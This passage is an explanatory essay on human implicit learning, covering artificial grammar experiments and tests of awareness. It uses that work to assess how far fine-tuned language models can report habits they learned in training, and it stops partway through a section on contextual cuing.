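# Human implicit learning and unverbalizable skills as a guide to the limits of language model self-report

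## What people know but cannot say, and why it is compared with language models

Implicit learning is learning a regularity without intending to and without being able to state it afterwards. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1960s, usually by exposing someone to a pattern, checking that their behaviour follows it, and then asking them what it was. In the past few years, researchers have begun to put similar questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Training gives these programs habits as well as information, and they may or may not be able to describe those habits.

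Native speakers can be sure that a phrase is wrong without being able to say why. In an interview on New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), the writer Mark Forsyth said that J. R. R. Tolkien wrote as a child about a "green, great dragon". His mother told him he couldn't have a green great dragon, but when he asked why not, she said she didn't know. English speakers put size before colour, and The Conversation's *Beware the bad big wolf* notes that they agree "red big dog" sounds wrong without knowing why. People who try to state the rule have to reconstruct it, and they can get it wrong. The popular version puts opinion before size, which "big bad wolf" breaks, and a reader who wrote in to Language Log's *Big bad modifier order* called Forsyth's claim "iffy".

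Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, created a comparable case in a language model. He had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, write recipes for 900 dishes, used find-and-replace to swap five ingredients (garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar) for fixed substitutes, and trained the model further on the altered recipes. No training example mentioned a ban. On 100 new dishes, the share of ingredient lists free of all five rose from 4% to about 90%. He then asked the model to list what it would use, then anything a traditional chef would use that it would avoid. On average it named 0.16 of the five.

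This resembles the case of Tolkien's mother, but part of it has a less interesting explanation. Before the extra training, when Agarwal asked what a professional chef would use, the model named at least one of the five ingredients for 93% of dishes. Afterwards it did so for 36%. The training had made the model less likely to write "garlic" in any context, including a list of ingredients it avoids. When Agarwal asked which ingredients the model would personally use, its answers matched its recipes on 87.8% of ingredient choices. He concluded that the model had trouble listing the ban on request, not a general loss of access. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because asking a model what it would put in a dish is close to asking for the recipe again. In the same analysis, the model left out garlic in only 19% of dishes, which cannot be true of a model that omits all five ingredients nine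 times in ten, so the figures probably describe different models or different prompts. The study is one preprint on one small model, useful mostly because it shows how many things can keep a model from describing its habits.

### The vocabulary

Implicit knowledge shows in performance, but its holder cannot put it into words when asked. Explicit knowledge is what its holder can state on request, such as that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois. Reportability is whether a person or system can put a given state or learned tendency into words on request. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, such as avoiding butter or preferring risky bets. A self-report is a statement by a person or model about its own states, dispositions or reasons.

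Learning without intending to, holding knowledge one cannot state, and performing without attention are different things, though people often use "implicit", "unconscious" and "automatic" interchangeably for all three. Unintended learning can produce knowledge people cannot state, such as children's grasp of adjective order, or knowledge they can, such as the name of a bakery they have walked past for a year. Most cyclists learn to ride deliberately but cannot explain how they do it. A driver deep in conversation can change gear without attending to it and afterwards describe each step. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gives the example of a skier on a fast descent who concentrates fully on what his limbs are doing but still could not explain what keeps him upright.

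Only the question of what a learner can state carries over easily to language models. It is hard to say what it would mean for a model to intend to learn from its training data, since an outside procedure makes all the changes to the model. The word "attention" can also mislead, because in a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, it refers to an arithmetic operation that moves information from one place in a text to another, not to concentration.

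The philosophical literature takes its phrase for such knowledge from Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962): "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His first examples were cycling and swimming. On his account, a skilled person attends to the whole performance and merely relies on the small muscular acts that make it up, and so knows those acts only through what they contribute. He called this knowledge tacit. He did not equate it with unconscious knowledge, because awareness of the parts can range from full consciousness, as in a skier, to none, as in experiments where people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. He also granted that motion studies might one day reveal how a cyclist balances. He claimed only that the cyclist could ride before anyone had found out, which leaves open the possibility that people will later be able to state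 knowledge that nobody can state today.

The psychologist Arthur Reber first used the term "implicit learning" in print in 1967, to describe an experiment in which people became sensitive to the rules behind a set of letter strings, apparently without realising there were any. *Implicit Learning*, by Paul Reber, Batterink and colleagues, traces the idea to Arthur Reber's conversations with George Miller, who had worked with Noam Chomsky on formal grammars for human language. Those grammars looked too complicated for an infant to learn, and Arthur Reber wanted to reproduce that learning in the laboratory. Later researchers argued for decades about whether the learning was really implicit, because showing that learners have no awareness at all of what they learned means proving a negative.

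Philosophers have a more basic worry, which is whether there is any knowledge here to report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares speakers to cyclists. A cyclist's movements in rounding a corner fit a complicated set of equations, but she need not know the equations. Likewise, a rule of grammar might describe what a speaker does without her knowing the rule. Defenders of tacit knowledge accept that it would be an odd sort of knowledge. Martin Davies says it differs from ordinary knowledge in three ways: the knower cannot bring it to consciousness, it involves concepts that she possesses only tacitly, and it is cut off from inference with her other beliefs. Thomas Nagel suggested testing whether a speaker who is shown the rule recognises it "from the inside", as something she was following all along, and not merely by reviewing her own behaviour. Stephen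 Stich doubted that speakers would pass this test for the abstract rules that linguists actually write down.

The worry applies fairly strongly to the recipe model. Agarwal produced the avoidance by swapping ingredients, always replacing heavy cream with coconut cream, butter with olive oil, and so on. Five separate swapping habits would produce perfect compliance even if the model contained nothing like a list of things to avoid. In that case, a blank answer to a question asking for the list would be accurate.

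### What is inside a language model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Researchers can therefore measure a model's preferences without asking it anything, by checking which of two sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature it makes more probable. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared this measure with models' answers to direct questions such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" and concluded that the models fail to introspect. This failure goes further than that of Tolkien's mother, who could not give a rule but whose judgment of the dragon phrase did express her knowledge of English.

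A model's weights are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them. Training compares the model's predictions with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the text it is given, so they change with every prompt.

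The computation runs through a stack of layers, 32 of them in this model. At each position in the text the model keeps a vector, here a list of 4,096 numbers. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what that layer computes. In practice a layer can also use the vectors at earlier positions, through the attention operation. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token, so anything that affects what the model writes has to pass through the stream at some point.

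Information can pass through the stream without being put into words, but researchers can look for it directly in the activations. Agarwal recorded the vector at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict which of the five ingredients the coming recipe would leave out. At layer 8 the probe did no better than guessing from each ingredient's average rate, which was right 77.4% of the time. At layer 24 it was right 83.8% of the time. Some of that small gain may reflect the dish rather than the ban, since many dishes don't use soy sauce anyway.

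Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. Agarwal used LoRA, a common method that needs relatively little compute. It leaves each original table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds a correction, so the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin tables whose shared width is the rank. His corrections had rank 8. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a rank of 1 can be enough to change a model's behaviour in a way that it can then describe. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) attributes this to the simple trace that such fine-tuning leaves in the activations, roughly a constant shift in one direction.

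Learning in the weights differs from learning in the prompt. If a prompt contains ten recipes without garlic and asks what they have in common, the model can answer by consulting the recipes, much as a person can consult a page on the desk. If the ten recipes were instead fine-tuning examples and the question comes in a fresh conversation, the model has no recipes to consult. Training on them slightly changed many of its weights, and a correct answer has to come from that change. Drawing a conclusion this way, with no examples in the prompt, is called out-of-context reasoning.

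Studies of model self-report depend on keeping the two apart. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of choices between two condos, two loans, two holidays and so on. They then asked the model in separate conversations how much weight it gave each feature, so that it could not infer the answer from its earlier choices. Its answers correlated at 0.54 with the preferences its choices revealed, compared with 0.10 for the model without fine-tuning. This model therefore described what it had learned fairly well, while Agarwal's could describe almost none of what it had learned.

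### The argument from analogy

It is tempting to reason from people to models here, and the reasoning is easier to examine in steps:

1. People hold learned dispositions that they cannot report.
2. They cannot report them for some reason, R.
3. Language models share R.
4. So we should expect language models to hold learned dispositions that they cannot report.

Few would deny that people can ride a bicycle or put adjectives in the right order without being able to explain how, though it is disputed whether the same is true of the laboratory tasks. It is much harder to assess whether language models share the cause of this inability, and impossible until someone specifies that cause. If people cannot describe how they balance because of how the human brain divides up its memory circuits, the argument may not extend to transformers, which have no such circuits. It might extend to them if the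 cause is something more general about learning systems that also talk. The cause must also be sufficient on its own. If it blocks reports only in combination with another human feature, it tells us little about a machine that lacks that feature.

The conclusion is modest. It says that models will have some dispositions of this kind, which is compatible with their reporting many others well, as GPT-4o partly did. And the argument could fail while its conclusion stayed true, because researchers can test models directly. What the human case mainly offers is a set of candidates for R, along with some hard experience of how to tell them apart. Five recur:

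- The knowledge sits in a separate store, one that serves action and that speech cannot draw on.
- The knowledge is too weak, so that it can tip a choice one way or the other but cannot support an answer to an open question.
- The knowledge is in the wrong format, such as a pattern of muscular adjustments with no parts that correspond to words.
- The knowledge is not broadcast to the processes that speak, and does its work locally.
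- The report is guessed rather than read off, which means that the speaker gives whatever answer sounds plausible and the stored knowledge plays no part in it.

More than one of these explanations could be true, and the explanation could differ between skills. Each makes predictions that experiments can test on people and on models. If the knowledge is too weak to report, more training or a more sensitive question should make it reportable. If it is in a store that speech cannot reach, more practice should not help. If it is in the wrong format, it should need recoding first. If it is not broadcast, making it available to other processes should be enough to make it reportable.

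It is hard to test whether a self-report is a guess, because a guess can be right. *Strangers to Themselves*, a 2026 paper on what language models say about themselves, gives an example. On one benchmark, fine-tuning made models' descriptions of their own behaviour more accurate. But predictions made by averaging the behaviour of other models, with no information from the model in question, also improved, because fine-tuning had made each model more typical of the group. A model that described itself in generic terms would therefore have looked more self-aware after the training without having learned anything about itself.

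## Learning the rules of an artificial grammar without being able to state them

The best-known laboratory evidence that people learn rules they cannot state comes from experiments with artificial grammars, which are made-up sets of rules for generating meaningless strings of letters. The inventor of an artificial grammar knows all its rules, whereas nobody has a complete list of the rules of English. The inventor can therefore check a learner's judgments against the rules and see how much of the rules the learner can state.

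### The procedure

A simple artificial grammar can be drawn as four points, numbered 1 to 4, joined by arrows that each carry a letter. From point 1, M leads to point 2 and V leads to point 3. From point 2, T loops back to point 2 and V leads to point 4. From point 3, X leads to point 2. Following the arrows from point 1 to point 4 and writing down their letters in order produces a string, such as MTV, VXV or VXTTV. The T loop can be repeated any number of times. MXTV is not allowed because M leads to point 2, and no X arrow leaves that point.

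In his 1967 experiment, Arthur Reber had people memorise strings generated by an artificial grammar, telling them only that he was studying memory. Afterwards he told them that the strings had followed rules, without saying what the rules were. He then showed them new strings, half of them grammatical, and asked them to identify the grammatical ones. They got about 79% right, where guessing would give 50%. When he asked how they had done it, they mentioned strategies but could not state the rules.

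Later experiments mostly kept this design, and many found weaker learning. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, gave first-year psychology students ten minutes to study 20 strings and then had them judge 50 new ones twice each. Students who didn't know about any rules while studying got 63.3% right, and those told to look for rules got 60.2%. The difference is small enough to be chance, so looking for the rules seems not to have helped.

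Scores like these should be compared with those of untrained groups, because people who have studied nothing can score above 50% if the forbidden strings happen to look odd. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber (not Arthur) and Perruchet (2003) collected the scores of untrained groups from 16 experiments and found a range from 45% to 60%. A trained group's 60% could therefore mean a good deal of learning or none, depending on the test strings.

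### What the learners have learned

Arthur Reber argued that people acquire abstract rules, something like the diagram of points and arrows, and apply them without knowing that they have them. His best evidence was that this knowledge transferred to new letters. In a 1969 study he had people memorise strings and then changed either the letters or the rules. Their performance suffered little when only the letters changed, but it did suffer when only the rules changed. In the small grammar, swapping M, T, V and X for P, K, G and B turns MTTV into PKKG, so remembering the original letters alone would not help with the new strings.

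In 1977, Reber and Lewis had people study some of a grammar's strings, then asked them to rearrange scrambled letters into new grammatical strings. The frequencies of letter pairs in the answers correlated at 0.72 with their frequencies across every string the grammar could generate, but at only 0.04 with their frequencies in the strings people had studied. People seemed to have learned the grammar itself, not just the examples. Perruchet, Gallego and Pacteau (1992) note in *A Reinterpretation of Some Earlier Evidence for Abstractiveness of Implicitly Acquired Knowledge* that Reber later made this result one of the main supports for his view.

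Perruchet and Pacteau had a more mundane explanation. Pair frequencies varied about nine times less in the studied strings than in the full set, which made a strong correlation with them unlikely. Reber and Lewis had also made the scrambled puzzles from the strings they had not shown. Those puzzles were bound to contain more of the letters that were scarce in the studied strings, which pushed the answers towards the full set regardless of what people had learned.

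Lee Brooks proposed that people remember whole strings and accept a new one if it looks enough like an old one. This can also explain transfer, since a person could notice without any rules that PKKG resembles MTTV in having a doubled letter between two different ones. To test the idea, Brooks and Vokey varied separately whether a test string was grammatical and whether it resembled a studied string. According to Perruchet and Pacteau, the results gave the account qualified support. It works best when people go over a few strings many times, but under more usual conditions it leaves a substantial part of performance unexplained, especially for some people. A string one letter away from a studied string also shares most of its letter pairs, so an effect of resemblance may not come from remembering whole strings.

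The remaining possibility is that learners rely on fragments, meaning pairs or triplets of letters. Suppose someone who doesn't know the rules of the small grammar studies MTV, VXV, MTTV and VXTV, and remembers only which letters appeared next to each other: MT, TV, VX, XV, TT and XT. When tested, she rejects any string containing a pair she hasn't seen.

| New string | Does the grammar allow it? | Unseen pair | Her answer |
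|---|---|---|---|
| MTTTV | yes | none | accept |
| VXTTV | yes | none | accept |
| VXTTTV | yes | none | accept |
| MV | yes | MV | reject (wrong) |
| MXTV | no | MX | reject |
| VTTV | no | VT | reject |
| MTXV | no | TX | reject |
| MTVXV | no | none | accept (wrong) |

She gets six out of eight, or 75%, without knowing about the points and arrows. If she used her pairs on half the strings and guessed on the rest, she would average 62.5%. The psychology students scored close to that. The match is partly a coincidence of the example, but it shows how little knowledge such a score requires.

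The last string, MTVXV, distinguishes between the accounts. Someone checking only pairs would accept it because every pair is legal. A learner with the diagram would reject it, because a string has to stop once it reaches point 4, so VX can't come after MT. Someone checking pairs would reject MXTV, but someone comparing whole strings might well accept it because it differs by one letter from the studied string MTTV.

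In the first of Perruchet and Pacteau's three experiments, 30 students studied a list of 51 letter pairs instead of whole strings. The frequency of each pair matched its frequency in the strings that other groups studied. The students who studied pairs scored 57.2% on the full test, a little worse than those groups. But some forbidden strings were wrong only in their first letter, and students who had seen only pairs could not have known which letters come first. Without those strings, the students who studied pairs scored 61.0% and those who studied whole strings scored 59.3%, so seeing whole strings did not help on the rest of the test.

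The second experiment used forbidden strings of two kinds. Half contained an illegal pair, like MXTV, and half contained a legal pair in the wrong place, like MTVXV. Perruchet and Pacteau scored the answers so that a general habit of saying no would not count:

$$D = \%\,\text{of forbidden strings rejected} - \%\,\text{of permitted strings rejected}$$

Guessing gives a D of 0, and on a test with equal numbers of both sorts of string, accuracy is 50% plus half of D. The pair-learner in the table has a D of 50. Students had an average D of 19.6 on illegal pairs and 7.0 on misplaced ones, while control groups who had studied random strings scored about zero on both. Most of what the students learned was clearly which pairs were allowed, but the 7.0 was reliably above the controls' score, so they had learned something about position too. Much of that concerned the first pair in the string, which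 is the one people would be expected to remember.

In the third experiment, a new group of 58 students studied the strings and then rated each of the 25 possible pairs from 1 (sure it had not appeared) to 6 (sure it had). Pairs that had appeared averaged about 4.4 and the others about 3.3. Perruchet and Pacteau then used these ratings to simulate the sorting task, rejecting any string with an unrecognised pair. The simulation scored a D of 18.9 on the test from the first experiment, against 17.2 for the real students. Because they had adjusted the cut-off for "unrecognised" to each student's habits, it is less surprising that the simulation rejected about as many strings as people did. The adjustment affects the D score less directly, so the match in D is still fairly impressive. But it compares only group averages and does not show that any one student judged strings by these pairs.

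I see no reason in these results to think that people store only letter pairs, and transfer to new letters is still hard to explain with fragments alone. But fragments are enough to explain most of what people do on the standard test, which uses the same letters as training.

If learners have learned pairs rather than rules, they can't state the rules because they don't have them, as may have been the case with the recipe model. The students in the third experiment could say, with some accuracy, which pairs they had seen. Researchers dispute whether that awareness was complete and whether it was the knowledge the students had used. Reber and colleagues point out that healthy people will remember some of the strings anyway, and that these memories might play no part in their judgments. People with amnesia sort the strings about as well as anyone else, which is a reason to take that possibility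 seriously.

### How much learners can say

When people are asked to state the rules, their answers are hard to score. In *Role of Implicit and Explicit Processes in Learning from Examples* (1989), Mathews, Buss and colleagues used a more practical measure. They stopped learners at intervals and had them explain aloud, to an unseen partner, how to choose the right strings. Other people then attempted the task using only these instructions. They did better than chance, so the learners could put some of what they knew into words. But the people following the instructions did worse than the learners who gave them.

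Even partial or clumsy statements can raise the listeners' score. A learner of the small grammar who could say only that X always comes after V would let a listener reject MXTV and MTXV. Some of the gap between learners' and listeners' scores may reflect knowledge that learners could not express. Some may reflect knowledge they could have expressed but didn't think to mention, or that listeners misunderstood or forgot while sorting. So the listeners' score is best treated as a minimum for how much the learners could say.

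### Neural networks on the same task

In the late 1980s, researchers began to train small neural networks on the strings. Most used the simple recurrent network, which reads one letter at a time and keeps a record of what it has read. At each step it computes

$$h_t = f(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the current letter, $h_{t-1}$ is the network's internal state after the previous letter, $W$ and $U$ are tables of weights, and $f$ is a simple fixed function. From $h_t$ the network predicts the next letter, and it learns from its errors as a language model does. Because $h_t$ depends on everything before it, the network can in principle learn that VX may start a string but may not follow MT, which a table of pairs cannot capture.

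In 1989, Axel Cleeremans, David Servan-Schreiber and James McClelland trained such a network on a grammar of Reber's type and found the points of the grammar's diagram in its internal states. Nobody had given the network the diagram, and it contained only weights, with no list of rules. This makes rule-like behaviour weaker evidence for stored rules. It is also a problem for the view that learning without explicit rules must stop at fragments, since this network had learned something close to the whole grammar.

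One neural network needed 60,000 training strings to learn an artificial grammar. *Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2019) lists the training sizes in 16 earlier simulations, and all but two used thousands of strings or more. People need only a few dozen to a few hundred strings. A network that needs a hundred times as much training may be learning in a different way, even if its final scores are similar.

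The published version of the same study, *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2020), used similar amounts of training for people and networks. The 56 participants each judged 480 strings, with feedback after every answer, and the networks trained on 500. Two of the four grammars, A and B, were of the points-and-arrows kind. In the other two, the second half of a string depended on the first through fixed letter pairings. If P goes with T and N with H, then PPN had to continue as HTT in one grammar (the partners in reverse order) and as TTH in the other (the same order).

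People learned all four grammars. None of the 30 who worked on grammars A and B could report any part of the rules afterwards. For each of the other two grammars, three people could state the rule, and only they could point to the wrong letter in seven new faulty strings. The participants then got a printed diagram of the rules for 20 more trials, and their scores rose. They therefore seem to have lacked a usable form of the full rules, though they may have been working from fragments, since people doing so would also have benefited from the diagram. On multiple-choice questions about which letters tend to come first or follow an X, those who had learned A did better than those who had learned B, so some of the 30 knew more about the rules than others.

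Alamia and colleagues compared these people with recurrent networks and with feedforward networks, which take in the whole string at once. They tried many sizes and settings, picked the networks of each type whose final accuracy was closest to people's, and compared learning curves. The recurrent networks' curves were closer to people's on three grammars, and the two types were equally close on grammar B, the harder of the points-and-arrows pair. Across ten points-and-arrows grammars, the recurrent networks' advantage shrank as the grammars became more complicated.

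From this they suggested that recurrent networks model explicit learning and feedforward networks model implicit learning. The evidence is thin because it depends on the assumption that people learn simple grammars more explicitly, which the researchers measured directly for only two of the ten grammars. Neither type of network could report what it had learned, because its only output was a judgment about the string. These studies model how someone might learn a grammar, but they don't explain why that person can't then describe it.

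### GPT-4o and o3-mini on made-up languages

Language models can both do the task and answer questions about it. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Ma and Xu (2025) ran three artificial-language experiments, originally designed for people, on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason before it answers. The models were not fine-tuned. They saw the made-up language in the prompt, could still consult it during the test, and then answered questions in the same conversation about how they had done the task.

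The first experiment used nine invented nouns, such as "mawg" and "tomber", with plural endings. In one version, five nouns took the regular ending "-ka" and the other four each had their own ending. In the second version, three were regular and six were exceptions. Ma and Xu presented the nouns in short stories and then asked for the plurals of six new nouns. They ran each model 15 times on each version and afterwards asked how it had chosen the endings and what patterns it had noticed.

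| | Used "-ka" on new nouns | Runs that noticed a regular pattern | Runs that named "-ka" as the regular ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 5 regular nouns | 65.0% | – | – |
| Adults, 3 regular nouns | 51.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, 5 regular nouns | 41.7% | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-4o, 3 regular nouns | 5.0% | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| o3-mini, 5 regular nouns | 75.6% | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| o3-mini, 3 regular nouns | 56.7% | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

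With five regular nouns, GPT-4o put "-ka" on four in ten new nouns but never identified it as the only regular ending. This is some evidence that the model followed a pattern it couldn't state, though it is weakened by the runs that named both "-ka" and "-po" as regular, since those runs did describe a pattern, if wrongly. With three regular nouns, the model hardly used "-ka", so there was little for it to report. In o3-mini, runs that recognised the pattern also tended to use it more, at least in the version with three regular nouns (a correlation of 0.66).

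The 15 runs also came from only three random orderings of the stories, each run five times. Ma and Xu ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next token every time, so repeats of the same ordering would tend to be nearly the same. "0 of 15" may therefore be closer to "0 of 3". Ma and Xu give no matching counts of what the human learners could say.

The second experiment is more interesting for self-report. Each sentence had two phrases, each made of a marker word followed by a content word, and each marker went with only certain content words. People and models saw 24 examples, then judged whether 96 sentences were grammatical. People's errors fell over the four rounds, from 6.5 to 2.1 out of 24 when the markers were frequent. The two models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, did not improve. Both rejected every ungrammatical sentence, but o3-mini also rejected nearly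 all the grammatical ones, and GPT-4o accepted only about 60% of them.

When asked how it had judged the sentences, o3-mini often answered that it had counted a sentence as correct only if it matched one of the examples. This is an extreme form of Brooks's account, and it fairly describes what the model had done. GPT-4o could tell markers from content words, but it didn't work out in any run which markers went with which words. Its judgments do not seem to show the same failure, although Ma and Xu say they do. It accepted 60% of the good sentences and none of those with mismatched markers, so it was responding to the match somehow, even though it didn't describe it. It could have done this by checking whether each pair of words appeared together in the examples, as the pair-learner does with letters, in which case it would have had no general rule to describe.

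In their third experiment, Ma and Xu used grammars A and B from Alamia and colleagues, but reduced the training to 120 strings with feedback. Both models improved with practice and did better on A than on B, as people had. Both also answered more of the seven follow-up questions correctly for A. Ma and Xu call the questions a test of implicit knowledge, but Alamia and colleagues had used them to measure explicit knowledge, and answering "which letters are likely to follow X?" in words means stating something about the grammar. Ma and Xu did not ask the models to state the rules of either grammar, so their results can't be compared with those of the 30 people who could report no rules.

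OpenAI has replaced both models several times, and the failures might not recur in newer ones. In other work, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that language models can infer rules from examples, state them and revise them as new evidence comes in, and that they fit people's learning better than symbolic models built from logical primitives. People can often state rules of that kind too. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) is closer to the letter strings, because it concerns how learners extend a pattern using grammatical form rather than meaning, but it found that people and models generalise in quite different ways. If so, a model that gives a wrong account of an artificial grammar may be describing, more or less correctly, a pattern that no human learner would have picked up.

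## How to test whether someone can report what they know

Someone who sorts letter strings well but cannot explain how may have learned something other than what the researcher asked about, or may have learned exactly that but not recalled it when asked. Until researchers have ruled out both possibilities, the failure to explain is weak evidence of unconscious knowledge.

How much learners seem to know depends heavily on the test. Perruchet and colleagues observe that researchers such as Arthur Reber, who think people can never consciously access some of their knowledge, tend to ask people to recall what they learned, while their critics ask people to recognise it. Recognition is the easier test, and when Nelson gave people both tests on the same items in 1978, recognition picked up items that people had failed to recall, but recall never picked up items that they had failed to recognise.

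### The information and sensitivity criteria

In *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed the evidence for unconscious learning and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established it. They set two criteria for a convincing test of awareness. The information criterion requires the test to cover the information that actually improves people's performance. The sensitivity criterion requires it to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance test does.

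They applied both to a 1987 experiment by Lewicki and colleagues, in which people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen contained the digit 6. The trials came in groups of seven, and the digit's places on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 determined its place on trial 7. People got faster across 4,608 of these seventh trials and slowed down when the researchers changed the rules, so they had learned something about the sequence, but none of them could state a rule.

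Lewicki and colleagues counted people as aware only if they could give a complete sequence, meaning the four places and the one that followed. But trial 6 was informative by itself. If the digit appeared in quarter A on trial 6, it was twice as likely to appear in A or D on trial 7 as in B or C. Someone who had learned only this would have responded faster, but would have counted as unaware even if she had reported it. The questions were also less sensitive than the speed test, because people took the speed test with the keys and display to jog their memory and answered the questions without them. They may also have assumed that the researchers wanted only full rules, and so left out their hunches.

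Asking people about a pattern while they are still learning directs their attention to it, so this doesn't solve the problem. In one experiment on learning to like or dislike pictures, people seemed aware of 18% of the pairings when asked only afterwards, and of 77% when also asked during learning. Shanks and St. John recommend making the two tests as alike as possible and changing only the instructions.

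These conditions are demanding, but an experiment can meet them. Lovibond (1992) showed people two kinds of slide, one of which came before an electric shock. Throughout, people moved a pointer to show how strongly they expected a shock. Some showed no sign of connecting the shock with the slide that came before it, either on the pointer or in a later interview. Their skin response, a measure of sweating, didn't differ between the two kinds of slide either. If it had, Lovibond would have had good evidence of learning without awareness.

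Shanks and St. John accept that, in many experiments, people performed better than they could explain. They object only to the conclusion that people learned unconsciously or have a separate system for doing so. Their two criteria therefore concern why this gap exists, rather than whether it does.

### Marking the string

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, tried a better way of asking people what they knew about an artificial grammar. Fifty undergraduates studied strings and then judged whether new ones were grammatical, alongside 15 controls. For each judgment, they marked the part of the string that they thought made it grammatical or ungrammatical. The researchers treated each mark as a rule and calculated how accurate it would be. Suppose a student marks an opening MT, and 70% of the test strings that open with MT are grammatical. If she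 knows only this rule, she should be right about 70% of the time when she uses it. Any accuracy beyond that would have to come from knowledge she hadn't reported.

Dulany and colleagues found no significant accuracy left over after accounting for the rules the students reported. The students had many conscious rules, often imperfect and limited in scope, that overlapped with the real grammar enough to produce their scores. On this account, the students could report what they knew, but Reber had asked for something else.

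Reber, Allen and Regan objected in 1985 that tests of this kind can also draw on implicit knowledge. A student who has to mark something may mark whatever looks right without being able to say why. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey rejected the criticism in *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment* (1985) and defended assessing people at the moment of judgment over relying on recall. The objection is still serious. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry pointed out that free report lets people decline to answer. Forced choice prevents this, but makes it unclear which kind of knowledge the answers reflect.

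They had also given learners the start of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. This test was more sensitive than the sorting task. Shanks and St. John think the learners answered it by conscious reflection, since they were under no time pressure, but admit that this is a strong assumption and may be wrong. Researchers who reject it, they point out, are left with free report, which is not sensitive enough to show that knowledge is absent, so each side has a reason to reject the other's preferred test.

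### Asking people whether they know

Another approach is to ask people whether they know something, rather than what they know. Zoltán Dienes and his colleagues proposed two such measures in 1995, on the view that knowledge is conscious if the person is aware of having it. The guessing criterion uses only the answers that a person calls pure guesses. If those are right more often than chance, she has some knowledge she isn't aware of. The zero-correlation criterion compares her confidence with her accuracy. Someone who can tell when she knows should be right more often when she is confident, so if she isn't, she is unaware of her knowledge.

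People may say they are guessing when they mean that they are not very sure. Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) therefore had people bet a small or large amount on each answer, and argued that this was the best available measure of awareness. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is right, the expected gain from a bet that pays or costs the amount staked is

$$\text{gain} = \text{stake} \times (2p - 1)$$

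If someone has a $p = 0.6$ chance of being right, a bet of one token gains 0.2 on average and a bet of two gains 0.4. Anyone with any confidence should make the larger bet, so a small bet should mean the person is guessing.

Bets can understate what people know, because people dislike losing. Dienes and Seth (2009), in *Gambling on the unconscious*, had 40 students bet one or two sweets on each judgment about a letter string, while 30 others just said whether they were guessing or sure. The bettors bet one sweet 63% of the time, while the others said they were guessing 46% of the time. The more risk-averse the bettors were, the less aware their bets made them look (a correlation of 0.52). Betting was no better than words at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across both groups, students were right 73% of the time when confident and 60% when not, so by these measures they had some conscious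 knowledge and some unconscious knowledge. A second experiment removed the possibility of loss by letting people bet on a random process instead of their own answer. People who were equally willing to bet on either still sorted the strings better than chance.

Confidence ratings and bets measure whether someone knows that her answer is right, but not whether she knows why. Dienes and Scott, in *Measuring unconscious knowledge*, call the first judgment knowledge and the second structural knowledge. Tolkien's mother was sure that "a green great dragon" was wrong, but she did not know the rule. Even if her confidence had matched her accuracy perfectly, that would not have shown whether she knew it.

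Dienes and Scott had 25 volunteers sort strings and tick a box for the basis of each answer: guess, intuition, rules, memory or pre-existing knowledge. "Intuition" meant having some confidence in an answer without knowing why. Volunteers attributed 81% of their answers to guessing or intuition. Among volunteers who gave both kinds of answer, the answers they attributed to guessing or intuition were right 65% of the time, and the answers they attributed to rules or memory were right 76% of the time.

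The boxes seem to reflect a real difference, not just how people like to describe themselves, because the two sorts of answer also behaved differently. When the same string came up twice, people were more likely to repeat a mistake if they had ticked rules or memory, as Reber had predicted for conscious knowledge, though only ten people supplied enough data for the comparison. In a second experiment, instructions to search for rules improved the answers based on conscious structural knowledge, and a distracting task then made them worse. But Dienes and Scott did not ask people to state the rules they claimed to have, or press those who ticked "intuition", some of whom may have noticed a familiar opening pair and not thought it worth calling a reason.

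### How noisy tests produce "unaware" learners

Even a well-aimed question can give the wrong answer if researchers ask it too few times. The best evidence comes from contextual cuing, a task in which people search for a letter T among scattered Ls. Some layouts repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those. Afterwards they usually see the repeated layouts mixed with new ones and say which they recognise. If they do no better than chance, researchers call the learning implicit.

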